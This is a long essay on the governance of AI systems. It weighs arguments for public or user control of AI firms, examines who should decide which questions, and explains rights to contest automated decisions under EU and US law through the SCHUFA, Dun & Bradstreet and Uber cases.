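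Furendal therefore treats the data as a commons that people today and earlier generations built up. A company that turns it into a private product is like a landowner who fences off common land. Thomas Paine argued in 1797 that private ownership of land created a debt to those it shut out, and proposed paying everyone a sum at age 21. By the same reasoning, AI companies owe the public part of what they earn.

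A sceptic would reply that copying a website, unlike fencing a field, leaves it available to others. AI developers would then be more like the builders of a hydroelectric plant, who own the electricity but leave the river flowing. Furendal answers that the first companies took the data when it was uniquely cheap and plentiful. Websites have since begun to charge for it, and the web is filling with machine-written text, which may damage models trained on it. This answer was stronger in 2024 than it is now, because models have kept improving quickly. Getting to a resource early also seems to create a smaller obligation than taking it away from others.

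Furendal concedes that even if the argument succeeds, it shows only that companies owe compensation, which they could pay through taxes that fund a basic income. Common Wealth argues that because everyone shares in creating the models, everyone should share in their governance as well as their benefits. But a bricklayer whose employer underpaid her has a claim to her wages, and she would need another argument for a seat on the board. The same gap between a claim to money and a claim to control matters for US Senator Bernie Sanders's fair-share case for public shareholdings.

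### Protecting democracy

Furendal considers two arguments from democracy. The first extends a principle of the political scientist Robert Dahl, who held that if democracy is justified in governing a state, it must also be justified in governing a business. Managers at AI firms make decisions that change many people's lives without a public mandate. The obvious reply is that voters already control firms indirectly by electing governments that regulate them.

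The second argument is that firms may become too powerful for governments to regulate. Firms can lobby for weaker laws. They also have influence without lobbying, because governments that compete for investment are reluctant to tax companies that could move elsewhere. AI may add to the strain on public finances, since governments lose income tax when machines replace workers.

Furendal finds the case for collective ownership most compelling when it rests on this danger to the institutions that protect justice and democracy. He reasons that a tax can fix an unfair share of the profits and a rule can fix a harmful product, but neither will work against a firm strong enough to defeat them, so the public needs representatives inside the firm, where it makes its decisions.

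This is the best argument for changing who owns AI companies, but it is conditional. Furendal writes that private ownership *could* concentrate power to this degree, but he does not say how anyone would know that it had. Public ownership also has dangers. Common Wealth is cautious about it because governments have used new technology to extend surveillance and military power. A government that owned part of a dominant company would profit from the company's dominance, so it might regulate it more gently.

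### The case for leaving control with firms

**Competition already limits what firms can do.** Anyone who dislikes ChatGPT can switch to Gemini or Claude within a minute. Prices fall as models become more efficient, and several companies sell products so similar that Microsoft has called language models a commodity. When OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o, it brought the model back because customers were threatening to leave. A firm that fears losing its customers may serve them better than a committee elected by a few of them.

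The AI Now Institute replies that cheap models strengthen whoever owns the data centres and the routes to customers. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released an inexpensive and capable model in January 2025, the chip designer Nvidia lost nearly 17% of its market value in a day, but the shares of Amazon, Meta and Apple rose. This fits the institute's claim, but a single day's trading is weak evidence. A better reply is that competition helps only people who can switch suppliers. For example, an applicant whom a bank refuses credit can't change the credit-scoring software, even though the bank can. Ordinary chatbot users can switch, however, so competition does limit firms' power over them and weakens the claim that they suffer serious domination.

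**Investors need control.** Furendal cites estimates that training Google's original Transformer model cost about $900 in 2017, and that training its Gemini Ultra model cost about $190 million in 2023. Investors who put in that much want to know that nobody will give their money away. Users with a deciding vote might choose lower prices and higher usage limits, and they would lose little if the company then failed. Wright reports a broader version of this defence, in which owners' freedom to move their capital makes the whole economy more dynamic.

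Furendal points to the Apollo programme and to Operation Warp Speed, the US government's push for COVID-19 vaccines, as evidence that public money can pay for very expensive research. Anthropic's funding is a more direct answer, because public investors, Amazon and Google have all put money into the company without controlling it. These investors may still care who controls it. Anthropic's founders own shares and lose money when the company does badly, which would not be true of most users.

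**Users lack time and knowledge.** A person with one vote among a billion has almost no chance of changing the result, so she has little reason to study a model's behaviour or a company's accounts. Those who do vote may not be typical users, like GPT-4o's most devoted admirers. Users also want different things, and in Hansmann's theory of ownership, such disagreement among owners is itself a cost.

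This is a good objection to holding a referendum on every setting, but representation can answer much of it. Wright describes policy juries, in which a small group chosen by lot considers a question on behalf of everyone else. He and Lazar both hold that equality requires an equal opportunity to take part, which people may decide not to use. Most shareholders also know little about the companies they own and leave the work to representatives.

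**Regulation can fix the harms.** Governments made factories safer by passing laws, without changing who owned them. Italy's regulator got OpenAI to change ChatGPT within weeks, which no user could have done. An elected government also answers to people who never use a system but are affected by it. And if the problem with firms is that nobody can check their power, then the argument from domination is an argument for regulation.

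Furendal objects that regulation only lets citizens react to decisions companies have already made. Wright adds that industries often help write their own rules, as American airlines and energy companies do. Both points have force, but Wright's also applies to changing ownership. A company that can block a regulation can surely block a law that takes away its owners' control, as the Swedish unions discovered. Anyone who relies on Wright's point has to explain why ownership would be easier to change than the rules, or argue for acting before firms grow stronger.

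The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that deliberate social change tends to do more unintended harm than unintended good, and that the harm grows with the size of the change. Wright rejects this as a general law but admits that there are too many historical examples to ignore. Those examples are a reason to try new arrangements on a small scale first and to keep a way to reverse them.

### What is open to evidence

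Balch's first premise is a moral standard, so no data could refute it. The same is true of the claims that unchecked power is wrong in itself and that humanity owns its culture in common. The claims below are about facts, so researchers could test them.

| Claim | A test | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Economic power dominates decisions about AI systems | Draw up control inventories for many systems and look at what happened in past disputes | Courts, regulators or users often reverse firms' decisions |
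| The pursuit of profit causes the injustice | Compare firms, public agencies and nonprofits that use algorithms for the same task | All three make similar errors and handle complaints equally badly |
| Repairing algorithms changes little | Follow systems for several years after an audit or a new right of appeal | Unfair differences between groups shrink and stay small |
| Competition disciplines firms | Record how many users leave after an unpopular change, and what the firm does next | Few leave, or the firm keeps the change even when many do |
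| Investors need control | Compare the terms on which firms with strong and weak investor votes raise money | Both kinds raise similar sums at similar cost |
| Users know too little to decide | Give randomly chosen users time and evidence, then have independent experts judge their decisions beside managers' | The users' decisions are as well informed |
| Firms can defeat regulation | Trace bills and enforcement cases that large AI firms opposed | Strict rules pass, and firms obey them |

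The second test matters most for Balch. If public agencies treat people as badly as companies do, moving power away from companies will not by itself make algorithms just.

### From "firms hold too much power" to "users should hold it"

Even if firms hold too much power, it does not follow that users should have it. Balch calls for empowering "end users" at the start of his paper and "social actors" at the end, and in between he contrasts the interests of companies with those of society. He treats end users, social actors and society as the same group without arguing that they are.

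Wright's framework does not close the gap, because social power belongs to people who act together. Lazar distinguishes a group, which has rules for membership or for making decisions, from an aggregate, which is just a number of individuals. He gives Facebook's users as an example of an aggregate, and ChatGPT's users are one too. They would have to organise to hold social power, and they might then use it against other people. For example, if a delivery app's customers could vote for faster deliveries, they would have the kind of unchecked power over couriers that Balch objects to in firms.

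Wright's own principle of democracy gives a say to people whom a decision significantly affects, whether or not they use the product. The word "user" can hide the difference between using a system and being affected by it, and writers define the word differently. In research on domination, including Maas's, "end-users" often means the people a system judges, such as loan applicants, and "users" means the banks.

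The three grounds also support claims by different people. The argument from domination gives a claim to anyone subject to the power, which includes some users and many non-users. The fair-share argument gives one to everyone who helped build the common stock of data, which is nearly everyone alive. The argument from democracy protects citizens, but not those of every country equally. Furendal notes that if the United States nationalised its AI companies, most of the world's population would still have no influence over them.

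Balch's conclusion therefore needs a seventh premise, that users are the people a system affects or can be trusted to speak for them. This is roughly true of a decision to retire a chatbot model, which mainly affects the people who talk to it, but false of a credit score, which lenders use to judge other people.

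## Deciding who should hold the power, and over which decisions

Anyone who wants to move power over an AI system has to settle which decisions to move and who should get them. Political philosophers face the same problem when they ask who belongs in a democracy. *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* (Miller, 2020) splits it into who may take part in a decision, which issues they may decide, and where their decisions apply. Oxford City Council, for example, decides about rubbish collection in the city but not about health services, and Miller sees nothing obviously undemocratic in that. Similarly, users could have a right to decide what a chatbot remembers about them but not what it will tell people about poisons.

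### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

Companies and campaigners often talk about "democratising AI", but they mean different things by it. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, distinguish four meanings:

- Use: more people can use AI systems, because the systems are cheap, easy to operate or part of everyday software.
- Development: more people can help to build or adapt AI. More than 1,000 volunteers, for example, spent a year developing BLOOM, a language model that works in 46 languages.
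- Profits: the money AI companies earn reaches more people, through taxes, donations or payments to those whose work trained the models. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, firms would bind themselves to give away part of their profits in any year when these exceeded a large share of the world's economic output, such as 1%. That would currently be more than $1 trillion.
- Governance: more people influence decisions about how AI is built, used and shared, through elections, public hearings or assemblies chosen by lot.

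Only democratising governance gives people a say in decisions. A free chatbot account lets more people use AI, but a control inventory would not list the account holder among those who can take or block a decision. *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research* (2024) notes that many researchers treat democratisation as a matter of access.

Wider access to AI can conflict with democratic control over it. When Stability AI let anyone download its image generator, Stable Diffusion, more people could use the model and build on it. Emad Mostaque, then the company's chief executive, defended this approach by warning against "a centralised, unelected entity" controlling such powerful technology. But the company alone decided to release the model, and no later vote could reverse that decision because nobody can recall published weights. Conversely, if citizens vote to restrict a dangerous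 model, fewer people can use it, study it or build on it.

Wider use of AI can also leave its benefits concentrated. *The AI Democratization Paradox* examined the introduction of machine translation in more than 100 Wikipedia language communities. Volunteers produced much more material without any loss of quality or readership, but the benefits went disproportionately to communities that already had plenty of resources. Sharing profits creates a different conflict, because a public fund that depends on AI companies' profits has a reason to favor high subscription prices, while users want low ones.

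Seger and colleagues conclude that governance should take precedence, because wider access is desirable only if it fits the interests and values of the people it affects. They suggest that anyone who only means "available to everyone" should say "broad accessibility".

### Whether the public should decide at all

In *Against Democratizing AI*, the philosopher Himmelreich (2022) opposes the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI. He argues that wider participation does not answer a real need for legitimacy, duplicates existing institutions, and would consume a lot of resources.

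In *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) identify eight "traps", common arguments against democratising AI that seem plausible but that they consider mistaken. They conclude that democratisation may well have drawbacks, but that people should not dismiss it too early or for bad reasons.

In *How to really democratize AI*, Zimmermann answers two objections to democratic control of AI. The first is that democracies decide badly because they are slow, divided and vulnerable to misinformation. Zimmermann accepts this but considers control by company boards worse, and wants to strengthen the journalists and activists who help the public judge. The second is that democratic control is impossible because a few firms already dominate AI and most people do not understand it. Zimmermann replies that this belief is self-fulfilling, because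 power will stay with those firms if the public remains passive. People also need to know what is being used before they can object to it. Several German states, for example, use police software from the American company Palantir under names such as HessenData and VeRA, which obscure its origin.

Whether company control is worse probably depends on the decision. A firm's engineers are likely to know better than voters whether a filter catches instructions for making nerve gas, but they have no such advantage in deciding how a chatbot should discuss abortion. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) separates arguments against rule by experts that concern results, such as the worry that experts will increase inequality, from those that concern the wrong of imposing values on people, which better experts would not remove. Himmelreich's worries about cost and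 duplication apply to both kinds of argument. They are a reason to consult the public on a few important decisions and to use existing legislatures where those can do the job.

### Who should count: the case of a rented flat

Suppose a landlord pays for software that scores people who apply to rent a flat. The software combines each applicant's income, credit history and court records, and recommends accepting or refusing them. The landlord is the end user, and the applicant is an affected person who may never see her score.

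If power over tenant-screening software goes to those who use it, landlords will govern it. Imagine 100 applicants, of whom 10 would stop paying the rent. With a lenient cut-off, the software refuses five of those 10, along with 10 people who would have paid. With a strict cut-off, it refuses eight of the 10, along with 30 people who would have paid. The strict cut-off therefore spares landlords three more bad tenants but turns away 20 more people who would have paid. Where many people compete for each flat, landlords lose almost nothing by refusing those 20, so they have good reason to vote for the strict cut-off. They might also vote to add more records and keep the reasons for refusals secret. Applicants could then be worse off than if the software were controlled by a firm that feared being sued for discrimination.

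Giving landlords power over screening software would not always hurt applicants. A landlord with empty flats loses rent when the software wrongly refuses someone. A landlord who can overrule the software's score can also help an applicant whose record contains a mistake. But in both cases the applicant depends on the landlord's interests or goodwill.

A second rule gives a say to everyone a decision affects. Robert Dahl stated it for governments in 1970, and many writers now extend it to companies. Dahl saw problems with it, as *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) explains. For example, people who pay more tax might claim more influence, and a friend in Latin America suggested to him, half seriously, that the friend's own people should vote in US elections. In the flat example, the rule gives a say to the applicant, but also to the landlord, the neighbours and all the other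 applicants, since refusing one applicant improves the others' chances.

*Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle* (Warren, 2024) makes the rule more manageable by limiting it to essential interests, such as food, education and shelter, and by giving people a stronger claim the more a decision affects those interests. An applicant who needs a home would then have a stronger claim than a neighbour who wants someone quiet next door. Warren also answers an objection from the philosopher Robert Nozick. In Nozick's example, several people want to marry someone who loves somebody else. The choice affects all of them, but none of them should have a vote on it. Warren replies that a right to a say can't include a right to impose an essential life choice on another person. By the same reasoning, a woman letting a spare room in her own home has a stronger claim to choose for herself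 than a company letting 5,000 flats.

Miller argues that a selection committee should consider every candidate's interests impartially, but that candidates do not sit on the committee. By that standard, an applicant should not vote on her own application, but a tenants' organisation could still help decide which records the software may use for everyone. Miller accepts that affected people sometimes have a right to be consulted, and more rarely a right to join those who decide. Fung and Gray also mention weaker kinds of influence than a vote, including speaking at a public meeting, having a union, and rules that oblige decision-makers to review how their decisions affect people.

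A third rule, which Dahl proposed in 1989, gives a say to all adults who are subject to an association's binding decisions. Miller generally prefers it as a guide to who should have a vote, because people who must obey rules are at risk of domination and a vote gives them some protection. But the rule gives the applicant a vote only on housing law, not on the software, because the software's refusal does not require her to do anything and she can apply for another flat. This reasoning is less convincing if nearly every landlord in town uses the same score. Miller writes mainly about law, but the subjection that concerns him shapes a person's life by opening some options and closing others. A score that can shut someone out of most of a town's flats comes close to that. Warren objects that the rule concentrates on states, although much of what limits people's ability to govern their own lives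 comes from elsewhere.

The last rule favours those who contributed to the system, including earlier renters, whose records trained the software. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that people who supply data usually get neither payment nor influence over the terms. Contributors have a good claim to help decide whether a firm may reuse their rental records. But counting only contributors would leave out first-time renters and recent immigrants, whom the software might rate lower because they have no record.

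Calls for participation often don't address these conflicts. *Participatory AI* (Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues, 2025) argues that both the people who use AI and the people who live with its consequences should have a say. It draws on projects that researchers and Scandinavian trade unions began in the 1970s, when computers were changing factory and office jobs. The workers affected often used the new technology themselves, so the two groups largely overlapped. But the landlord and the applicant are different people with partly opposed interests, and giving both a say does not settle whose view prevails.

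One way to settle it is to agree on limits before anyone uses the software. Bachmann and colleagues give the example of a system that filters job applications, which the people concerned might approve only if its bias stays below a binding threshold. For the flat, tenants and landlords could agree, or a legislature could decide, that the software may wrongly refuse at most 15% of reliable applicants. Of the 90 reliable applicants in the example, the lenient setting refuses 11% and would pass, while the strict one refuses 33% and would fail. Landlords could still choose any tool and setting that met the limit.

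Giving power to affected parties can hurt end users too. Bachmann and colleagues also imagine a chatbot that helps school pupils choose a university course. Their ten stakeholders are the education authorities, the parents' associations and eight educational institutions, each of which wants the answers to promote its own agenda. The pupils are not on the list. With one vote per stakeholder, the institutions could outvote everyone else and keep the chatbot from mentioning apprenticeships. Bachmann and colleagues therefore suggest that some stakeholders' preferences may deserve more weight than others'.

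### When users' choices harm other people

A strong objection to giving users power over every decision is that their use of AI can endanger people who have never used it. Seger and colleagues give the example of an AI tool for discovering drugs, which would mainly benefit pharmaceutical researchers but which other people could easily use to find new toxins. If users controlled the safety limits on such a tool, their potential victims would have no say.

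The public can set the limits, so the objection does not show that firms should. Laws already restrict certain medicines, treaties restrict nuclear weapons, and regulators oversee laboratories that handle dangerous materials. A legislature could license trained researchers to use the drug-discovery tool, and the medicines they found could still reach anyone who needed them.

Public limits also have problems. A firm may notice a new kind of misuse within hours, while a legislature may take years to respond. Firms therefore need some freedom to act first, but a law could require them to report what they did and let a public body overturn it. Voters might also ban harmless uses they dislike, so individuals and minorities need constitutional protection. National laws also apply only within a country's borders, and the harm may cross them.

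Restrictions may also fail, whoever imposes them. In 2023 Meta gave only approved researchers and some others access to the weights of its LLaMA model, but the weights leaked within about a week. Google published a technique for copying styles in AI-generated art but withheld the code because of possible misuse. One person reproduced the technique in 11 days and released it publicly.

### Sorting the decisions

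A reasonable first guide to who should make a decision is how much it affects people other than the person making it. The table applies this test to some common decisions.

| Decision | Who should decide | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tone and length of a chatbot's replies | The individual user | The choice mainly affects her |
| Whether it remembers her earlier conversations | The individual user | The information is mostly about her |
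| Default settings | Users together | Most people keep the defaults |
| How the firm may use conversations | Users together, within data protection law | One person's refusal hardly changes what the firm can do |
| Help with weapons, fraud and other dangerous tasks | The wider public | The victims may not be users |
| Whether landlords may use AI to screen tenants, and within what limits | The wider public, with tenants and landlords represented | Landlords may gain at applicants' expense |

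Some decisions are hard to assign. A chatbot that flatters a person in a mental health crisis can do serious harm, which may justify public rules on tone for children and people at risk, even though tone seems like a private matter. Memory can involve other people, as when a user tells a chatbot about her sister's illness and the sister never agreed to have it stored. Users voting on data terms could also approve the sale of conversations that contain other people's secrets.

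Safety limits can also reach too far into private life. An adult who asks about the risks of a drug she intends to take is mainly endangering herself, so she has a better claim to an answer than someone who asks how to poison a neighbour. But the same information may be useful to both, and the chatbot can't reliably tell which of them is asking.

Defaults on political subjects are perhaps the hardest case. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) lists influential default behaviours among the controversial matters that democratic processes could help settle. How a chatbot describes election candidates can affect citizens who never use it, which is a reason to involve the wider public. But a government that controlled those descriptions could favour itself. Giving the decision to an assembly of citizens chosen by lot, independent of both the government and the firm, would be safer than giving it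 to either.

Somebody also has to decide who makes which decisions. Bachmann and colleagues want people to decide democratically how much weight each group gets, perhaps through a council with expert advisers. But someone must first choose the council, and Miller warns that asking another democratic body to do it leads to an endless regress. In a democracy, an elected legislature is a practical place to start, because it already represents both landlords and tenants and can change the arrangement if it works badly. It has a weaker claim to decide for a chatbot's users in other countries, because it does not represent them.

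## Giving people the right to contest automated decisions

When a bank refuses a person a loan, she cannot leave the scoring system behind the refusal or vote on how it works, but the law may let her contest the decision. Contestability means she can do this in practice as well as in law. The bank and the scoring firm keep their owners and their rules, but she gains some control because she can get a single decision reversed.

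Europe's main rules on automated decisions are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 15 entitles people to a copy of the data a firm holds about them and, when a machine makes the decision, to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Article 22 forbids decisions "based solely on automated processing" if they have legal effects or affect someone just as seriously. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

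Article 22 has three exceptions. A firm may automate such a decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if she explicitly consents. When a firm relies on the contract or on consent, it must still let her reach a human, give her view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automation must contain its own safeguards.

Suppose a woman in Cologne applies on a bank's website for a €5,000 loan to replace her boiler and is refused within seconds. The bank buys scores from a credit agency and refuses anyone below 60. Her score is 52 because the agency's file on her includes an unpaid phone bill that belongs to a stranger with the same name.

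### Learning that a machine decided

Both the bank and the agency must tell her about automated decisions even if she doesn't ask, but the information is often in a privacy notice that she is unlikely to read. National laws based on the EU's 2023 consumer credit directive, due to apply from November 20, 2026, should help. If a lender refuses her after an automated assessment, these laws must require it to tell her that the assessment was automated and explain how she can have a human review it.

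A harder problem arises when a credit agency scores an applicant and a bank refuses the loan, because each can deny having made the decision. The agency can say it only supplied a number, and the bank can say a clerk approved the refusal. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with this in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. According to a lawyer's summary, *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, a consumer whose credit application had failed because of his SCHUFA score asked how the agency had calculated it. In its judgment, *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, only the bank would have had a duty to explain the decision, and it didn't know how the score was calculated.

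The ruling left the man's own case undecided. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains that the German court still had to find out whether the score had determined the refusal, whether one of the exceptions applied, and whether SCHUFA had met the conditions for it. The woman in Cologne would also have to show how heavily the bank relied on her score, and the evidence is in the bank's files.

### Getting the data and the reasons

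She can write to both companies for her data. The first copy is free, and they have a month to reply, or three for a complicated request. The agency's reply should include the score as well as the phone bill. She can then demand that the agency correct its file, without having to argue about algorithms.

A person needs reasons for a decision if the data is accurate but she thinks the system weighted it wrongly. The leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer the court calls CK. The credit agency Dun & Bradstreet, which had assessed her automatically, told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

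In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that Article 15 gives people like CK a genuine right to an explanation. The firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, briefly and in plain language. Neither a complex formula nor a list of every step in the calculation is enough, but telling the person how far different data would have changed the result may be. For the woman in Cologne, the explanation could be one sentence saying that her score would have been 66 without the unpaid phone bill.

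Dun & Bradstreet also argued that its method was a trade secret. The CJEU decided that a firm making this argument must show the disputed material to a regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian law that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at risk was therefore incompatible with the GDPR.

In *Dun & Bradstreet*, the legal scholar Metikoš calls the ruling a "pyrrhic victory" for people who want to contest AI decisions. The ruling promises them an explanation they can understand, but it leaves out detailed technical information and adds a burdensome procedure for handling secrets. Most applicants would learn more from the sentence about the phone bill than from a formula. But a simple explanation is hard to check, and CK's own explanation seems not to have matched her result. An expert appointed by the Vienna court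 wanted her to receive the formula, her score on each factor, and a list of scores the agency had calculated in the six months before and after hers. The CJEU did not adopt that standard.

An Austrian court had already ruled in October 2019 that the agency owed CK more information. The city authorities refused to enforce the judgment, so she had to sue again. More than five years after that first ruling, the CJEU sent the case back to the court in Vienna. The dispute began with a €10 phone contract, and few people would pursue one that small for so long.

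### Reaching a human who can change the result

The woman in Cologne can ask the bank for a human review. The review will help only if the reviewer can look at the disputed bill, hear her account and approve the loan despite the score. If the reviewer sees only her score of 52, or has to justify every departure from it to a manager, the answer will probably be the same.

Research on whether people catch machine errors is mixed. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania whose staff used software to estimate the risk to each child. For a time, a fault made the software display some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*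 (Green, 2022) surveyed 41 policies that relied on human oversight and concluded from the available evidence that people cannot do what those policies expect.

One likely reason for the difference is that the hotline staff heard the call and could look up the family's records, so they had grounds to doubt a strange score. A bank could give its reviewers the same advantage by showing them the applicant's documents before the score.

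### Appealing outside the firm

If the bank refuses to change its decision, she can complain free of charge to a data protection authority or go to court. She can also claim compensation for harm caused by a breach of the GDPR. But the GDPR does not entitle her to a loan. If she wins, she will usually get a corrected file and a new decision, and by then she may have borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate.

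The EU's Digital Services Act shows how outside appeals work on a larger scale. It covers decisions by online platforms, such as removing a post or suspending an account. Users have at least six months to complain to the platform, which must not rely on software alone to resolve the complaint. They can also take the dispute to an independent body certified by a national regulator, at little or no cost, but the platform does not have to follow the ruling.

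In the first half of 2025, according to the European Commission, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about content on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. They overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. Many users therefore had a good case that the platform had failed to put right, although this doesn't mean that platforms get half of all their decisions wrong, because people with good cases are more likely to appeal. The number of disputes is also very small compared with the millions of moderation decisions that large platforms make every day.

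### The drivers against Uber and Ola

Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola took the companies to court in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. Some wanted their data and an explanation of how the apps matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings. Others wanted to know why Uber had deactivated their accounts for suspected fraud.

The first judgments, in March 2021, gave the drivers part of what they asked for. According to Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers, Uber had to disclose data behind its fraud accusations and about individual ratings, and Ola had to disclose drivers' fraud probability scores and earnings profiles. The judges believed that humans at Uber had meaningfully reviewed the fraud cases, so they did not make Uber explain its algorithm. But they ordered Ola to explain the algorithm it had used to deduct money from one driver's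 earnings. Legal scholars writing for EU Law Analysis (2021) had expected the GDPR's rules on automated decisions to remain unenforced, and noted that no court had ordered such an explanation before.

In April 2021 the same court ordered Uber to reinstate a group of dismissed drivers, according to UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021). Uber had not appeared in court to defend itself, so the order is weak evidence of how a contested case would have ended.

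The Amsterdam Court of Appeal went further in April 2023. The drivers' lawyer, Anton Ekker, told the trade news site TaxiPoint that the judges had classed several of the companies' processes as automated decisions, including assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers and estimating the probability of fraud. Four deactivated drivers had also argued that no human had meaningfully reviewed their cases. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that the court agreed in three of the four cases. Uber had not heard the drivers, and it could not show that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome. Uber had to tell drivers which factors it had used and roughly how much weight each had carried. According to *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023), a summary by the EU research agency Eurofound,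 the judges also rejected trade secrecy as a reason for withholding the information needed to explain a decision.

ADCU, the union that supported the case, reports in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply* that Uber then sent two of the drivers, from Britain and Portugal, nothing useful about the automated part of its decisions. It sent only more details of its human review, which the appeal judges had already dismissed as a "symbolic act". In October 2023, six months after the drivers' victory, a judge ruled that Uber owed them €584,000, which is 146 days of penalties at €4,000 a day, and that the penalties would continue until it complied. The drivers still had no explanation, and winning did not restore their accounts because they had asked the court for information, not reinstatement.

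Other drivers went to a regulator through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a French human rights group, which took a collective complaint to France's data protection authority, CNIL, in 2020. CNIL passed the case to its Dutch counterpart, which fined Uber €824,990,000 in August 2026. CNIL's announcement, *Automated decisions* (2026), explains that Uber's software, without any human involvement, had suspended drivers for suspected fraud and suspended or permanently removed drivers with low ratings. The suspected fraud included taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare.

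Uber has appealed. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Uber fined 825 million euros over automated suspensions* that the company told Reuters the suspensions were usually brief and that it had never automated a permanent removal. Three earlier Dutch fines against Uber are also unresolved, according to Rijo (2026) in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. Money from the fines would go to the state, so drivers have to claim lost income separately.

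### New rights, and a proposal to narrow the old ones

Article 22 covers decisions that a human only rubber-stamps, but not those in which a human properly weighs a machine's output with other information. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act fills part of this gap. It covers decisions that are based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, such as those that score creditworthiness or manage workers, and that seriously affect a person's health, safety or fundamental rights. *Déjà vu?*, a comparison of the two laws, explains that the organisation using the system must tell the person what part it played and the main elements of the decision. The woman in Cologne could therefore ask for an explanation even if a clerk had properly considered her case, with the score as one factor, before refusing the loan. However, Article 86 would not entitle her to a new decision, and it applies only where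 EU law does not already give her the same right to an explanation. Because the Dun & Bradstreet ruling gave people such a right under the GDPR, the lawyer Radtke, in *Right to explanation*, has asked how much Article 86 adds.

Article 86 may also take effect later than its original date of August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems, until as late as December 2027 for credit scoring. If those rules are postponed, a bank could argue that there are no high-risk systems for Article 86 to cover until then, so an applicant should check the dates in the amended Act before relying on the article.

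The Platform Work Directive gives stronger rights to people who work through apps, whether or not they are employees. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The company must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and answer a request for review within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the company must correct it or pay compensation. If these rules had applied in 2018, Uber could not lawfully have let software decide even a brief suspension.

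EU countries had until December 2, 2026 to turn the directive into national law. If a government missed the deadline, a driver generally cannot enforce the directive against a private company, because a directive binds only governments. She can still use the GDPR, which applies directly.

Her rights under the GDPR may shrink. The Commission's proposal on the AI Act was part of a larger package, the digital omnibus, which would also change the GDPR. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes the package's aim as cutting businesses' compliance costs, and the Commission expects it to save up to €5 billion by 2029. Under the package, firms could refuse data requests made for purposes other than data protection, such as gathering evidence for an employment dispute. A person could also no longer show that automation was unnecessary merely by pointing out that a human could have made the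 decision.

Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas Le Bonniec, researchers for the European Trade Union Institute, applied the proposed changes to four past workplace cases, including those against Uber and Ola. According to Turki, they concluded that the drivers would have found it harder to get their data, and that Uber could more easily have defended automated fraud checks as necessary for its contracts. The institute represents workers' interests, and nobody can be sure how judges would have applied a different law. But the drivers did use their data as evidence in disputes about work, and the first change would let companies refuse requests made for that kind of purpose.

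In early December 2026, Articles 15 and 22 were still in force unchanged. The member states had agreed their position on October 21, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and the European Parliament was still discussing the package in mid-November. White notes in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that the governments want to keep the GDPR's definition of personal data. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) sees their position as protecting trade secrets while weakening data protection. The Council and Parliament still had to agree on a final text.

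### The same loan in California

In 2025 California's privacy agency adopted rules on automated decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and health care. Businesses must comply by January 1, 2027. A business must tell people before it uses an automated system to make these decisions, explain on request how the system reached its result, and in many cases let them opt out. It often doesn't have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human with authority to overturn the decision. The rules cover only systems that replace, or substantially replace, human judgment, so they don't apply if a person who understands the output reviews it and has the power to change the decision.

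These rules would rarely help people refused a bank loan, because California's privacy law exempts most data that federal financial privacy law already covers. Applicants would rely on older federal laws instead. A lender must give applicants the main reasons for a refusal, or tell them they can ask for the reasons, whether a person or a machine decided. If the lender used a credit report, it must name the agency that supplied it. Applicants can get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes, which the agency normally has 30 days to investigate.

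European law has the more ambitious right, but the US right is easier to use. The American system might well be quicker for the woman with the stranger's phone bill, because she would not have to prove that a machine had made the decision before getting reasons. But if her file were accurate and the score treated people like her unfairly, federal credit law would not give her a human review.

### One case at a time

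Balch's fifth premise was that repairing algorithms one by one leaves companies' power over them untouched. The same criticism applies to rights to contest decisions. The woman in Cologne may get her loan, but the bank still chooses the cut-off and the agency still chooses the formula. Other people with a stranger's debts in their files will get nothing unless they complain too, and those with the least time and money are the least likely to complain.

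Algorithmic management influences the work of 42.3% of EU workers, according to a 2024 survey cited in *Worker data rights under the GDPR and beyond*, a report from the German political foundation FES. Regulators could not examine millions of individual complaints. The report recommends full use of Article 80 of the GDPR, which allows organisations to act for the people affected. It also opposes the omnibus's limits on workers' access to their data.

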